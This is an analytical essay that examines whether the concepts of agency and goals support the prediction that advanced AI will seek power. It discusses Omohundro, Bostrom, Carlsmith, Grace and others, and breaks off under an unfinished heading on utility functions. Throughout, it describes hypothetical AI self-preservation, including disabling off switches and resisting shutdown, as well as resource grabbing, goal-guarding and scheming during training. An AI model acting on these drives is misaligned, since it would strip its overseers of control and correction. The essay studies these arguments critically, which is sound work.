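# Are the concepts of agency and goals precise enough to predict that advanced AI will seek power?

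## What is the prediction that advanced AI will seek power?

Many arguments that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe rest on the prediction that sufficiently capable AI systems will try to gain and keep power, whatever their makers built them to do. The reasoning is that power helps with almost any aim. "Power" here includes money, computing hardware, influence over people, and the ability to keep running when somebody wants to switch the system off. If such systems were capable enough and their aims clashed with human ones, people could permanently lose control of their future.

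*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, stated the idea early and forcefully, and *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave it the form that later authors usually quote. Both men reasoned from what it is to have a goal and be good at reaching it, not from experiments, and neither assumed that machines would be malicious or resemble people. Their argument can therefore cover systems nobody has built yet, but it also depends heavily on what "agent", "goal" (or "objective") and "power" mean. Here, an agent is a system that one can usefully describe as choosing actions because of what it expects them to bring about. People disagree about what more agency requires.

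### Goals and what helps with them

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Omohundro's favourite example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, Omohundro (2009) warned that without very careful design such a robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot could do all this while caring only about chess, because it can't play when it is off and would play better with more hardware.

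Omohundro borrowed the utility function from economics to connect an agent's goals to its choices. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. These numbers matter when the agent has to trade one thing against another, such as when a robot likes both chess and checkers but has time for only one. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility.

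Some invented numbers show how an instrumental goal falls out of this. Suppose a robot's utility is simply the number of chess games it wins, and it has time for 100 games. It wins half of them, so playing straight through yields 50 wins on average. Suppose it could instead give up the time for ten games to get hold of a faster processor, and would then win 70% of the remaining 90. That makes 63 wins. The processor appears nowhere in the robot's utility function, and yet an expected utility maximiser in this position will go and get it. (If getting the processor used up the time for 40 games, the robot would average only 42 wins, and it would do better to stay at the board.)

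Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. On his account, goal-seeking systems will model and improve themselves, turn their goals into explicit utility functions, protect those functions from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. His definition allows that designers might counteract the drives, but in the talk he was pessimistic about how far they could. For example, a system with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might treat the revulsion as a problem to work around, perhaps by building a second system to make the changes. He expected advanced systems to approximate expected utility maximisers because of a coherence argument, which holds that an agent must maximise expected utility or else accept avoidable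 losses, though whether that argument works is disputed.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom divided the reasoning into two parts. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. A very intelligent machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make paperclips. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and the thesis is much easier to accept on that definition than on one that includes wisdom. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, because it might not remain intelligent for long.

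This thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how likely real systems are to have them. Bostrom added that it does not imply that giving a machine the goal one wants is easy. Its role in the argument is to rule out the reassurance that a sufficiently clever machine would see for itself that counting sand is pointless.

The prediction comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals. Bostrom argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and circumstances, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

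Bostrom named five of these instrumental goals. The first is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. In a well-known example that has appeared in Scientific American, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its own off switch. The second is goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals, because a later self with different goals would work toward those instead. The other three are cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

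Each of these has conditions that people tend to leave out when they retell the argument. Software that can copy itself freely may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible, or to save the storage space taken up by a part of its utility function that it will almost never use. More intelligence is also not always worth the resources it requires. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and then digests part of its own brain.

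Bostrom went furthest on resources. He considered a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with mature technology, including spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Such an agent would give up very little to acquire more resources, so even slight benefits would justify continuing. An expected utility maximiser that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check that there were 32, provided it sacrificed nothing it cared about. Agents that can't expand so easily, or that have competitors of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more. The most alarming version of the thesis is therefore about a special kind of agent in a special position, as Bostrom acknowledged.

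### Carlsmith's six premises

Power is not on Bostrom's list, but later authors use the word for what the items on it have in common. Bostrom also did not develop the two theses into a full argument for catastrophe. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* only outlines an argument that building a superintelligence would by default result in existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

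Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, filled in the steps of the argument. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They do agentic planning, meaning that they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they have strategic awareness, meaning that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the third column gives their running product.

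| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Words it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | agentic, objectives, power |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | agentic, objectives |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | objectives, power |
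| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | objectives, power |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | power |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | power |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%, and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. Low and high guesses for the premises gave answers from roughly 1% to 40%. The product is also strictly a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

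The last column matters more here than the percentages. Premises 1 and 2 are about whether a certain kind of system will exist, so the meaning of "agentic" there determines which systems the rest of the argument covers. If it means very little, the first premise is easy to satisfy and the later ones are harder to defend. The prediction of power-seeking is in premises 3 and 4, which both attribute it to problems with a system's objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it guessed wrong about a share price, it is incompetent, and it is misaligned only if it was trying to do something its designers did not intend. This distinction assumes we can tell what a system is trying to do, and Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way of drawing it. Premise 6 is mostly a value judgement, but it depends on what "disempowerment"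 means in premise 5.

### Three claims under one name

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence. Bostrom's wording of that thesis contains an inference, marked by the word "implying". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) breaks this inference into parts and adds a further claim that the argument for catastrophe needs.

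Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money illustrates the difference. It helps with most of what people want, so Goal Realization is true of it, and most people do pursue some. But Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because although the money would be useful, Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people pursue money or any other form of power so far that they seek permanent control over everybody else, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

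Gallow also draws the first of these distinctions, between what would be valuable for an agent to have and what it would be rational for the agent to pursue, but gives a different reason for it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but becoming one would take more time than the wealth is worth, and the attempt would probably fail. The chess robot was in the same position when getting the processor meant giving up 40 games. The processor would have raised its winning rate just as much as before, but going to get it would have been a mistake. Gallow thinks the word "incentivised" often obscures this distinction. People argue that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, meaning that the resources would be useful to it, and then conclude that it will probably pursue them.

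It is easy to slide from the claim that a subgoal is useful to the claim that an agent should or will pursue it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that if your goal is good chess and more resources would help you play it, "then you should try to get more resources". This leaves out the downsides of trying and whatever else you care about. Survey articles can blur the distinction too. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, defines instrumental convergence as the usefulness of certain subgoals for many final goals, which is Goal Realization. It then remarks that, given the thesis, we might expect advanced goal-directed systems to pursue those subgoals.

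Some defenders do not assume that an agent will pursue power just because power would be useful. Bostrom's qualifications about the drawbacks of gaining power concern whether an agent would pursue it, and he tries to show that one sort of agent could expand through space without those drawbacks. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim and describes a possible exception, a system that runs an electricity grid. It plans cleverly to send electricity only to town A, though its designers wanted it to serve town B as well, but it never considers any plan that involves gaining influence. Training might produce systems like that, especially if it punishes visible power-seeking. Carlsmith thinks this would require something to have pruned the system's planning in a particular way, since by assumption it can see that power would help. This argument for Goal Pursuit deserves an answer,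 but it does not yet establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which also depends on how much power the system would seek and what it would sacrifice for it.

### What "precise enough" requires

Nobody needs a definition of "goal" that settles every borderline case before drawing conclusions about goals. Carlsmith says openly that several of his concepts are imprecise, and ranks muddle about agency among the likeliest ways for arguments of this type to mislead. He uses the concepts anyway, because he thinks the case for expecting power-seeking is strongest with them. That seems a reasonable way to proceed, as long as the argument meets one condition: the sense of a word that makes the conclusion follow must also be the sense in which the premise is true of real AI systems. An argument that uses one word in two senses, so that its premises do not connect, commits the fallacy of equivocation. Two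 lines are enough to show it:

> Anything with a goal has reason to stop people from switching it off.
> A thermostat has a goal, which is to keep the room at 20 degrees.

The argument that a thermostat has reason to stop people from switching it off uses "goal" in two senses. The premise that a system with a goal has reason to avoid being switched off is true only if a goal is an outcome the system plans for, with some grasp of what would happen if it were off. A thermostat has a goal only in the sense that there is a state it tends to produce. Neither sense makes both premises true, so the argument fails.

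Critics have made this charge against the real argument, with mixed success. As Bales and colleagues report, Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for Bostrom's narrow, means-to-ends intelligence, but hold that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and revise them. A machine with that richer kind, they argue, would not keep just any goal. If they are right, the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. Bales and colleagues answer that people in the past have endangered large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. They also point out that the argument needs only systems that are very good at tasks useful for gaining power. If this reply is right, the argument can use the narrow sense throughout, and the charge fails.

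This problem is harder to avoid with the word "misaligned". Some authors call a goal misaligned if it is undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad notes that this would include a system that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It would not be surprising if developers deployed systems with flaws that small, but it would be very surprising if those systems set out to disempower humanity as a result. To connect the two premises, a defender has to show that developers will deploy systems whose goals are badly wrong, or wrong in some specific and dangerous way.

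A definition of "power" can create the opposite problem by making a premise trivially true. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is useful to every agent by definition. But, as Gallow points out, what counts as power then varies with the agent's ends, and nothing in the definition makes an AI's power come at humanity's expense. Premise 5 needs a kind of power that does. Carlsmith comes close to this problem when he describes power as useful "almost by definition", but he avoids it by listing particular things, including money, computing, energy and social influence, and treating their usefulness as an empirical matter. Mathematical treatments define power more exactly, but each defines it differently.

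The remaining term is "agent". Carlsmith explicitly excludes thermostats, bottle caps and forest fires. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as an agentic planner on his definition because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. But that model covers only the game. It doesn't represent AlphaGo's off switch or the people who could press it, so Carlsmith says AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness. "AI agents already exist" is therefore true in one sense of "agent", and "capable agents have reason to seek power" may be true in another, so the two claims together don't show that AlphaGo has reason to seek power. Carlsmith was less sure about GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that predicts text. He thought such a system might do something like agentic planning as it writes, and that its text need not reveal whether it does.

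## What makes something an agent with goals?

The prediction that advanced AI will seek power assumes that these systems will have goals and act on them. Thorstad notes that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit take this for granted, and often treat the systems as something like expected utility maximisers. But people define agency in ways that include very different things, and a looser definition usually lets us predict less. So it helps to ask which systems each account counts as agents and what it lets us predict about them.

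### Predicting a system by treating it as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave one of the most permissive accounts. He suggested that we can predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy he called the intentional stance. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants. On this account, a thing has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and we don't have to look inside it to check.

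A chess player who assumes that a strong chess program wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. The player doesn't need to work through the program's calculations, which nobody could do by hand. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, uses "want" in this behavioural sense. It claims that being able to finish long tasks and having wants are more or less the same fact. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays, for example, reliably steers the board toward checkmate, as if checkmate were its goal. If the essay is right, AI systems will look more like agents as they get better at long tasks.

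The stance works well on chess programs because we already know what they are for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing two usually lets us infer the third. We know roughly what dogs want, so if a dog sneaks into the kitchen when its owner leaves, we can infer that it believes there is food there. People are unsure what drives a language model has, or whether it has any, so its actions don't settle what its beliefs or goals are. This is a serious limitation for predicting power-seeking, because the prediction concerns what systems would do in situations that nobody has observed yet.

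The usefulness of the stance also depends on who is using it. Someone who knows nothing about computers may find it easiest to predict a laptop's behavior by assuming that it wants to install its updates, but that is no reason to expect the laptop to seek power.

Philosophers also disagree about whether successfully predicting a system's behavior by treating it as an agent shows that it is one. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), treating it this way is a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if describing AI systems as agents is useful, and perhaps even indispensable for explaining them, that is at least good evidence that they are agents. The disagreement matters less for forecasting, because a system that reliably acts as though it wants to stay switched on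 is equally hard to switch off whether or not it really has that desire. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for discussions like this one, which concern how a system behaves.

### Looking for goals inside the system

Other accounts make agency depend on what causes the behaviour. In the belief-desire account, which Donald Davidson made influential in 1963, a person who puts money into a vending machine acts intentionally because their desire for a drink and their belief that the machine will supply one caused them to do it. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that this leaves out intentions. We can want a drink and decide against it, but once we intend to buy one, we have settled the matter until we have a reason to reconsider. Intentions also lead to further intentions, such as to bring money.

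On the belief-desire-intention account, an AI system could have a model of the world and a ranking of outcomes and still not be an agent, because it never commits to a course of action. Such a system could still pursue a goal persistently. A chess program that recalculates its best move every turn has no lasting intentions, but it keeps pursuing checkmate throughout the game.

The account has a well-known flaw. Suppose a party guest plans to drop a glass as a distraction, and thinking about it makes the guest so nervous that the glass slips. The right mental states caused the right event, but the guest did not drop the glass on purpose. Philosophers have tried for decades to rule out such cases but haven't agreed on how. The problem mostly doesn't matter for forecasts about AI, since they don't depend on cases like this.

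Philosophers usually understand beliefs, desires and intentions as real states inside the agent. On this view, called realism about agency, a system is an agent because of structures that we could in principle find by examining it. *Can AI systems have free will?*, for example, defines desires as representations of a target state or rankings of possible states. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a stricter test. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective, and represents that objective explicitly.

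If realists are right, looking inside a system could tell us things we can't learn from its behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* contrasts a behavioural approach with one that examines how an agent represents and uses its goal. For example, two delivery robots might perform identically on every test, although one has memorised its routes and the other has a map and a representation of its destination. By looking inside them, a realist could predict that if a road closed, only the robot with the map would find another way.

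Knowing what to look for is difficult. It is hard to say what a human brain represents explicitly, if anything, so the test may be too strict even for people. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers must look at a model's behaviour as well as its internal representations to identify its desires. In practice, realists therefore need some of the same behavioural evidence as Dennett.

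The philosopher Tom Cochrane sets a much stricter standard for having goals in *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026). Cochrane thinks that a thermostat regulates temperature without having a goal, and that AI agents have no goals of their own either. They come up with complex and unexpected subgoals, but these serve goals that come from the people who program and instruct them. In Cochrane's view, living things are different because their minds develop out of keeping their bodies alive. Even if Cochrane is right, the prediction of power-seeking could still be true, because it is about subgoals. A system that seized resources to achieve a user's goal would be doing what Omohundro and Bostrom warned about.

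### Ngo's six traits

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with goals with six traits that come in degrees. A system has self-awareness if it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. It has planning if it considers a wide range of possible plans, including long ones, and consequentialism if it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale is how much its choices respond to distant and long-term effects. Coherence is how much the whole system works toward the plan it judges best, and flexibility is how well it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

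A calculator probably has none of these. A satellite navigator that steers drivers around traffic jams is slightly consequentialist. A question-answering system could contain a great deal of knowledge and still lack planning or consequentialism.

These traits are more directly relevant to power-seeking than the other accounts are. A system without self-awareness, like AlphaGo, has no reason to protect its off switch. Scale matters because large amounts of resources are of little use for a small goal. In Ngo's example, someone who wants to put a cup on a table would give up if this somehow required achieving world peace first, because the goal only made sense in an ordinary context. An AI system's goals might be limited in the same way, but Ngo was unsure whether training would produce such limits. The content of a goal also matters, because a system could score highly on all six traits and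 never seek influence if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

The chess program in the table searches ahead through possible moves, and the language model can also use tools, for example to run code or send messages.

| | Intentional stance | Belief, desire, intention | Internal goal representation | Ngo's traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: "it wants 20 degrees" adds nothing to knowing how it works | No: it commits to no plans | Doubtful: it stores a target but searches for nothing | Practically none |
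| Chess program | Yes, within the game | Partly: it evaluates positions but may form no lasting intentions | Yes, within the game | Strong planning and consequentialism on the board, no self-awareness, tiny scale |
| Language model with tools | Often, though its apparent goals can change with the prompt | Partly: it writes plans and follows them, but may drop them easily | Unsettled | Planning and flexibility, with self-awareness, scale and coherence in dispute |
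| Person | Yes | Yes: the account was made for people | Presumably, though nobody can say exactly where | All six, none completely |
| What the label lets us predict | Behaviour in familiar situations, if we know the goal | That the system will take steps toward what it has settled on | Behaviour in new situations, if we can read the representation | Which kinds of power would be of use to the system |

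The accounts agree on whether people are agents with goals, and nearly agree on whether thermostats are. They disagree most about language models, the systems whose behavior we most want to predict.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

One explanation for the disagreement is that "agent" does not pick out a single natural kind, which is a category that reflects how the world is divided up independently of our interests. Gold is a standard example of a natural kind, and weeds are a standard counterexample.

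Sceptics compare agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Once we know how a system represents the world, makes decisions and acts on them, there is no further fact about whether it is really an agent. The word is a convenient summary, which works well among humans and could mislead us about machines. In particular, it encourages us to think of the utility maximiser as the true agent, and of every actual agent as an imperfect copy that will become more like it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine both behavioural and internal ways of attributing goals and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. (Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome.)

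Defenders of the concept of agency reply that it is not arbitrary, because evolution favours organisms that sense their surroundings and steer toward what they need, and reinforcement learning favours similar behaviour in machines. They add that many useful concepts in biology, such as species, have fuzzy boundaries.

The prediction that advanced AI will seek power doesn't require agency to be a natural kind, but it needs more evidence if agency isn't one. Members of a natural kind tend to share many properties, so if agency is one, seeing a system plan well would be some reason to expect other traits of agents, such as having goals beyond its current task. Otherwise, we have to check for each trait separately, because a system might plan brilliantly without having such goals.

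### Grace's pseudo-agents

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace objects that the argument for existential risk from AI may use "goal-directed" in one sense in its first step and another in its second. As Grace sets it out, the first step gives reasons to expect that superhuman AI will be goal-directed: goal-directed systems are useful to people, training may produce them by accident, and coherence arguments may imply that they become more goal-directed over time. The second step is the claim that most goals would be disastrous for such a system to have.

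The second step works for utility maximisers, at least for many utility functions, because of instrumental convergence. Agents whose goals seem compatible can still come into conflict if they need the same resources. For example, a world of red cubes would satisfy both somebody who wants everything to be red and somebody who wants everything to be a cube, but they will compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

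A system can also push toward an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to bring it about, and Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents. They certainly exist, because exact utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could perform, so humans are pseudo-agents at best. Grace describes a rough spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A thermostat that also controls the windows is further along, and a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire is much further along. Humans may not be very far along this spectrum, but Grace thinks they already resemble utility maximisers enough to be alarming.

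The objection therefore rests on what Grace calls weak pseudo-agents, which make an outcome much more likely but resemble maximisers even less than people do. For example, a robot built from a huge number of well-chosen reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could tidy a house reliably. But it doesn't search for ways to make the house tidy, so we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ways of doing so, or to cope with a very different house. It also wouldn't tend to turn itself into a maximiser, unless some of its reflexes happened to make it modify itself.

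Grace concludes that the market will probably favour a middling level of goal-directedness. People want goal-directed systems because they can hand over an objective and let the system work out the strategy, which weak pseudo-agents do less well. But if a maximiser with slightly wrong goals is catastrophic, a milder version is probably a nuisance, and customers will notice. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. That level may still be more than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

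The objection is that the argument includes no estimate of how strong the forces favouring goal-directedness are, or of how much goal-directedness disaster would require. Grace imagines, for example, a future in which AI systems run stock portfolios and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan strategically, but they behave as a person trying to make Walmart profitable would, and don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains.

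Some of Grace's scenarios now look less plausible. In one, most demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about in the world. Companies now build large numbers of AI agents that pursue objectives over many steps. But this doesn't answer the objection, because an agent that works on a task all day could still be a pseudo-agent.

### Does the difficulty of the task settle it?

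Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, call a system goal-directed if it ensures fairly reliably that some objective is achieved, however it works inside. This definition does not rely on utility maximisation. Grace's tidying robot meets it, and they agree that the robot may be harmless. They focus on how hard the objective is.

Driving a car across town is easy enough that a safe system could do it. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't must, "almost tautologically", find new and strange routes to it, and they expect most such routes to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect people to want harder and harder things from AI. Some of these, such as preventing all diseases, are hard in themselves. Others become hard through competition. For example, if one party uses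 a very good AI system to place its election advertisements, the other party now has to beat that system.

They accept Grace's point that people won't knowingly deploy systems that cause disasters. But people might fail to notice that things are going wrong, or safety methods might work up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly. They think safe ways to achieve difficult objectives should exist, but nobody yet knows how to build systems that reliably use them. They admit that this rests more on intuition than quantitative argument.

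This is a good reply to the idea that weak pseudo-agents could do everything we want, but it relies heavily on difficulty, and objectives can be difficult for different reasons. Cochrane lists feats of AI agents that range from hacking technology start-ups to solving some of the world's most famous open mathematical problems. Those problems were hard by Jenner and Treutlein's standard, because humanity had failed to solve them, and the agents found new routes to the answers. But finding a proof does not require influence over anybody, even if more computing power makes it easier. The reply is much more persuasive about objectives that are hard because other people stand in the way.

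### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Grace's distinction concerns how consistently a system pursues an outcome. Carlsmith's later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), makes a related distinction about how the pursuit works internally. A system with clean goal-directedness has something like a slot that contains its goal, and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. If training changed the contents of the slot, the same engine would smoothly pursue the new goal. In a system with messy goal-directedness, the pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and it is hard to say which parts are final goals and which are instrumental goals, beliefs or skills.

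Carlsmith admits he is not fully clear about the distinction, and connects it to an older one. A "sphexish" system (named after *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasps) seems to pursue a goal but relies on brittle rules that stop serving that goal when circumstances change slightly. Humans are probably somewhere in the middle. We can reason about how to do a task we have never seen before. But we also sometimes reach into the cookie jar without deciding to, and many people are honest without calculating whether honesty benefits them.

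More capable systems won't necessarily be cleaner. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons explicitly about every trade, though those instincts would fail in a different market. Any mind with limited resources and experience faces this trade-off, so Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI to remain messy to some extent.

Carlsmith points out that humans are messy agents and seek power anyway. This shows that an agent can be dangerous without a separate component that stores its goals. It is weaker evidence that such agents seek power because they have worked out that it would be useful. As Ngo points out, evolution also gave people a drive toward power itself, and it is hard to tell how much of human ambition comes from that drive and how much from instrumental reasoning. An AI system that was just as messy but lacked the drive might behave quite differently.

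Messiness also makes some dangers less likely than others. Carlsmith's report is about one of these, scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. A clean system could apply all its abilities to pretending, but a messy system's abilities may be mixed together with its values. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will get in the way however hard he tries. An AI system that only pretended to care about its tasks might have the same trouble.

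Scheming may also require more goal-directedness than the tasks in training do. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts to many situations in ways that help it win, but it would need to be far more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan for power. Saying that AlphaStar "has a goal" might only mean that its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, scores well in training. Carlsmith acknowledges that arguments about instrumental convergence need more than this, namely goals that a system reasons about and continues to pursue in unfamiliar situations. In that report, Carlsmith sets aside whether advanced AI will have such goals, but warns that an excessive focus on utility maximisers may have led the whole discussion astray.

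### What a language model wants

Dennett's account is a form of interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain this as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They raise it because language models can make up a new name and use it to refer to a new thing, which is hard to explain if a model is merely a store of human text but easy to explain if it has intentions. Interpretationists can say that the model has intentions without saying that it is conscious or even intelligent, since on their view very simple creatures can have desires.

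Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the same approach to desires in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025). The approach treats each possible desire as a hypothesis about behaviour. For example, a chatbot might want to help its users, or it might want their approval. Both hypotheses predict a polite and useful answer to most questions, but they predict different answers when a user has made a mistake and would rather not hear about it. To say what the chatbot wants, we would need to know which hypothesis better explains its behaviour across many such situations.

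This only works if the rules limit which explanations are allowed. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. Interpreters therefore need a standard for what a rational agent would believe and do. Wilder and a doctoral student, Khurram Yamin, tested language models against one such standard in simple decisions with a fixed set of options. Strong models nearly met it, which Wilder takes as a reason to say that they have beliefs, at least in such tasks.

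The evidence about desires is more mixed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough to count as promoting goals. They find some support in experiments with games but judge the evidence inconclusive. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports an experiment in which models wrote essays and grant abstracts for imaginary competitions where winning would bring about some outcome. The models did not write better for outcomes they had said they preferred, although telling them that they were "world-class" at the task could improve their work. If a desire is something that moves an agent to act, then these models' stated preferences were not good evidence of what they desired.

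Wilder also asks whether the desires would belong to the underlying model, the model with its instructions, or the model with a whole conversation. The same model can play characters who want incompatible things, so perhaps we should think of it as a platform that simulates many agents. The answer affects what we should predict about power. A character that exists only for one conversation has little time to gain or use power, unless it cares about what happens afterwards. A desire of the underlying model would be present in every conversation at once.

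## Must a capable system maximise expected utility?

If becoming more capable forced a system to maximise expected utility, disagreements about what "agent" means would matter much less. We wouldn't have to decide whether a language model has intentions, or how far it is from being one of Grace's pseudo-agents, because any sufficiently capable system would become the kind of agent that Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about. Coherence arguments, like the one Omohundro relied on, are the main attempt to show that capability has this effect. They usually combine a theorem about preferences with the claim that advanced systems won't accept avoidable losses.

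### The theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among options. An option can be a guaranteed outcome or a gamble, such as a coin flip between two outcomes. The theorem applies when the agent's preferences meet four conditions, called axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | An agent that breaks it |
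|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them | It finds neither of two jobs better, and a small pay rise for one doesn't settle the matter |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C | It prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples |
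| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when that chance is low enough | It would like an extra dollar, but would not risk its own destruction for one at any odds |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative in both gambles is the same | It prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a coin flip between coffee and water to one between tea and water |

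An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is some utility function for which it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. We can work out these utilities from its choices. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. We can set the utility of tea at 1 and water at 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting coffee for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, then coffee has a utility of 0.7. By the theorem, utilities found this way also predict the agent's other choices. For example, it will give up a coffee for an 80% chance of tea and a 20% chance of water, because that gamble has an expected utility of 0.8.

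The utility function describes the agent's preferences, and the agent need not store or calculate it. The theorem is not about intelligence or what happens to agents that break the axioms, so it doesn't rule out a highly intelligent machine that breaks all of them and does very well.

### Money pumps

Coherence arguments fill this gap with money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent is willing to make one at a time, but that together leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.

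Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas, and apples to cherries, and will always pay a dollar to swap one fruit for another that it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10. It pays a dollar to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for cherries, and a third to swap the cherries for an apple. It now has an apple again but only $7, and it is ready to repeat the same trades. Decision theorists call this strategy dominated, because refusing every trade would have left the agent with the same fruit and more money.

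This is a persuasive argument against circular preferences, at least for an agent that often gets such offers. But to show that a capable system must maximise expected utility, we would also need a similar argument for every other axiom, and a reason to think that AI systems will avoid these losses in practice. Even then, the conclusion might not tell us much.

### A utility function for any behaviour

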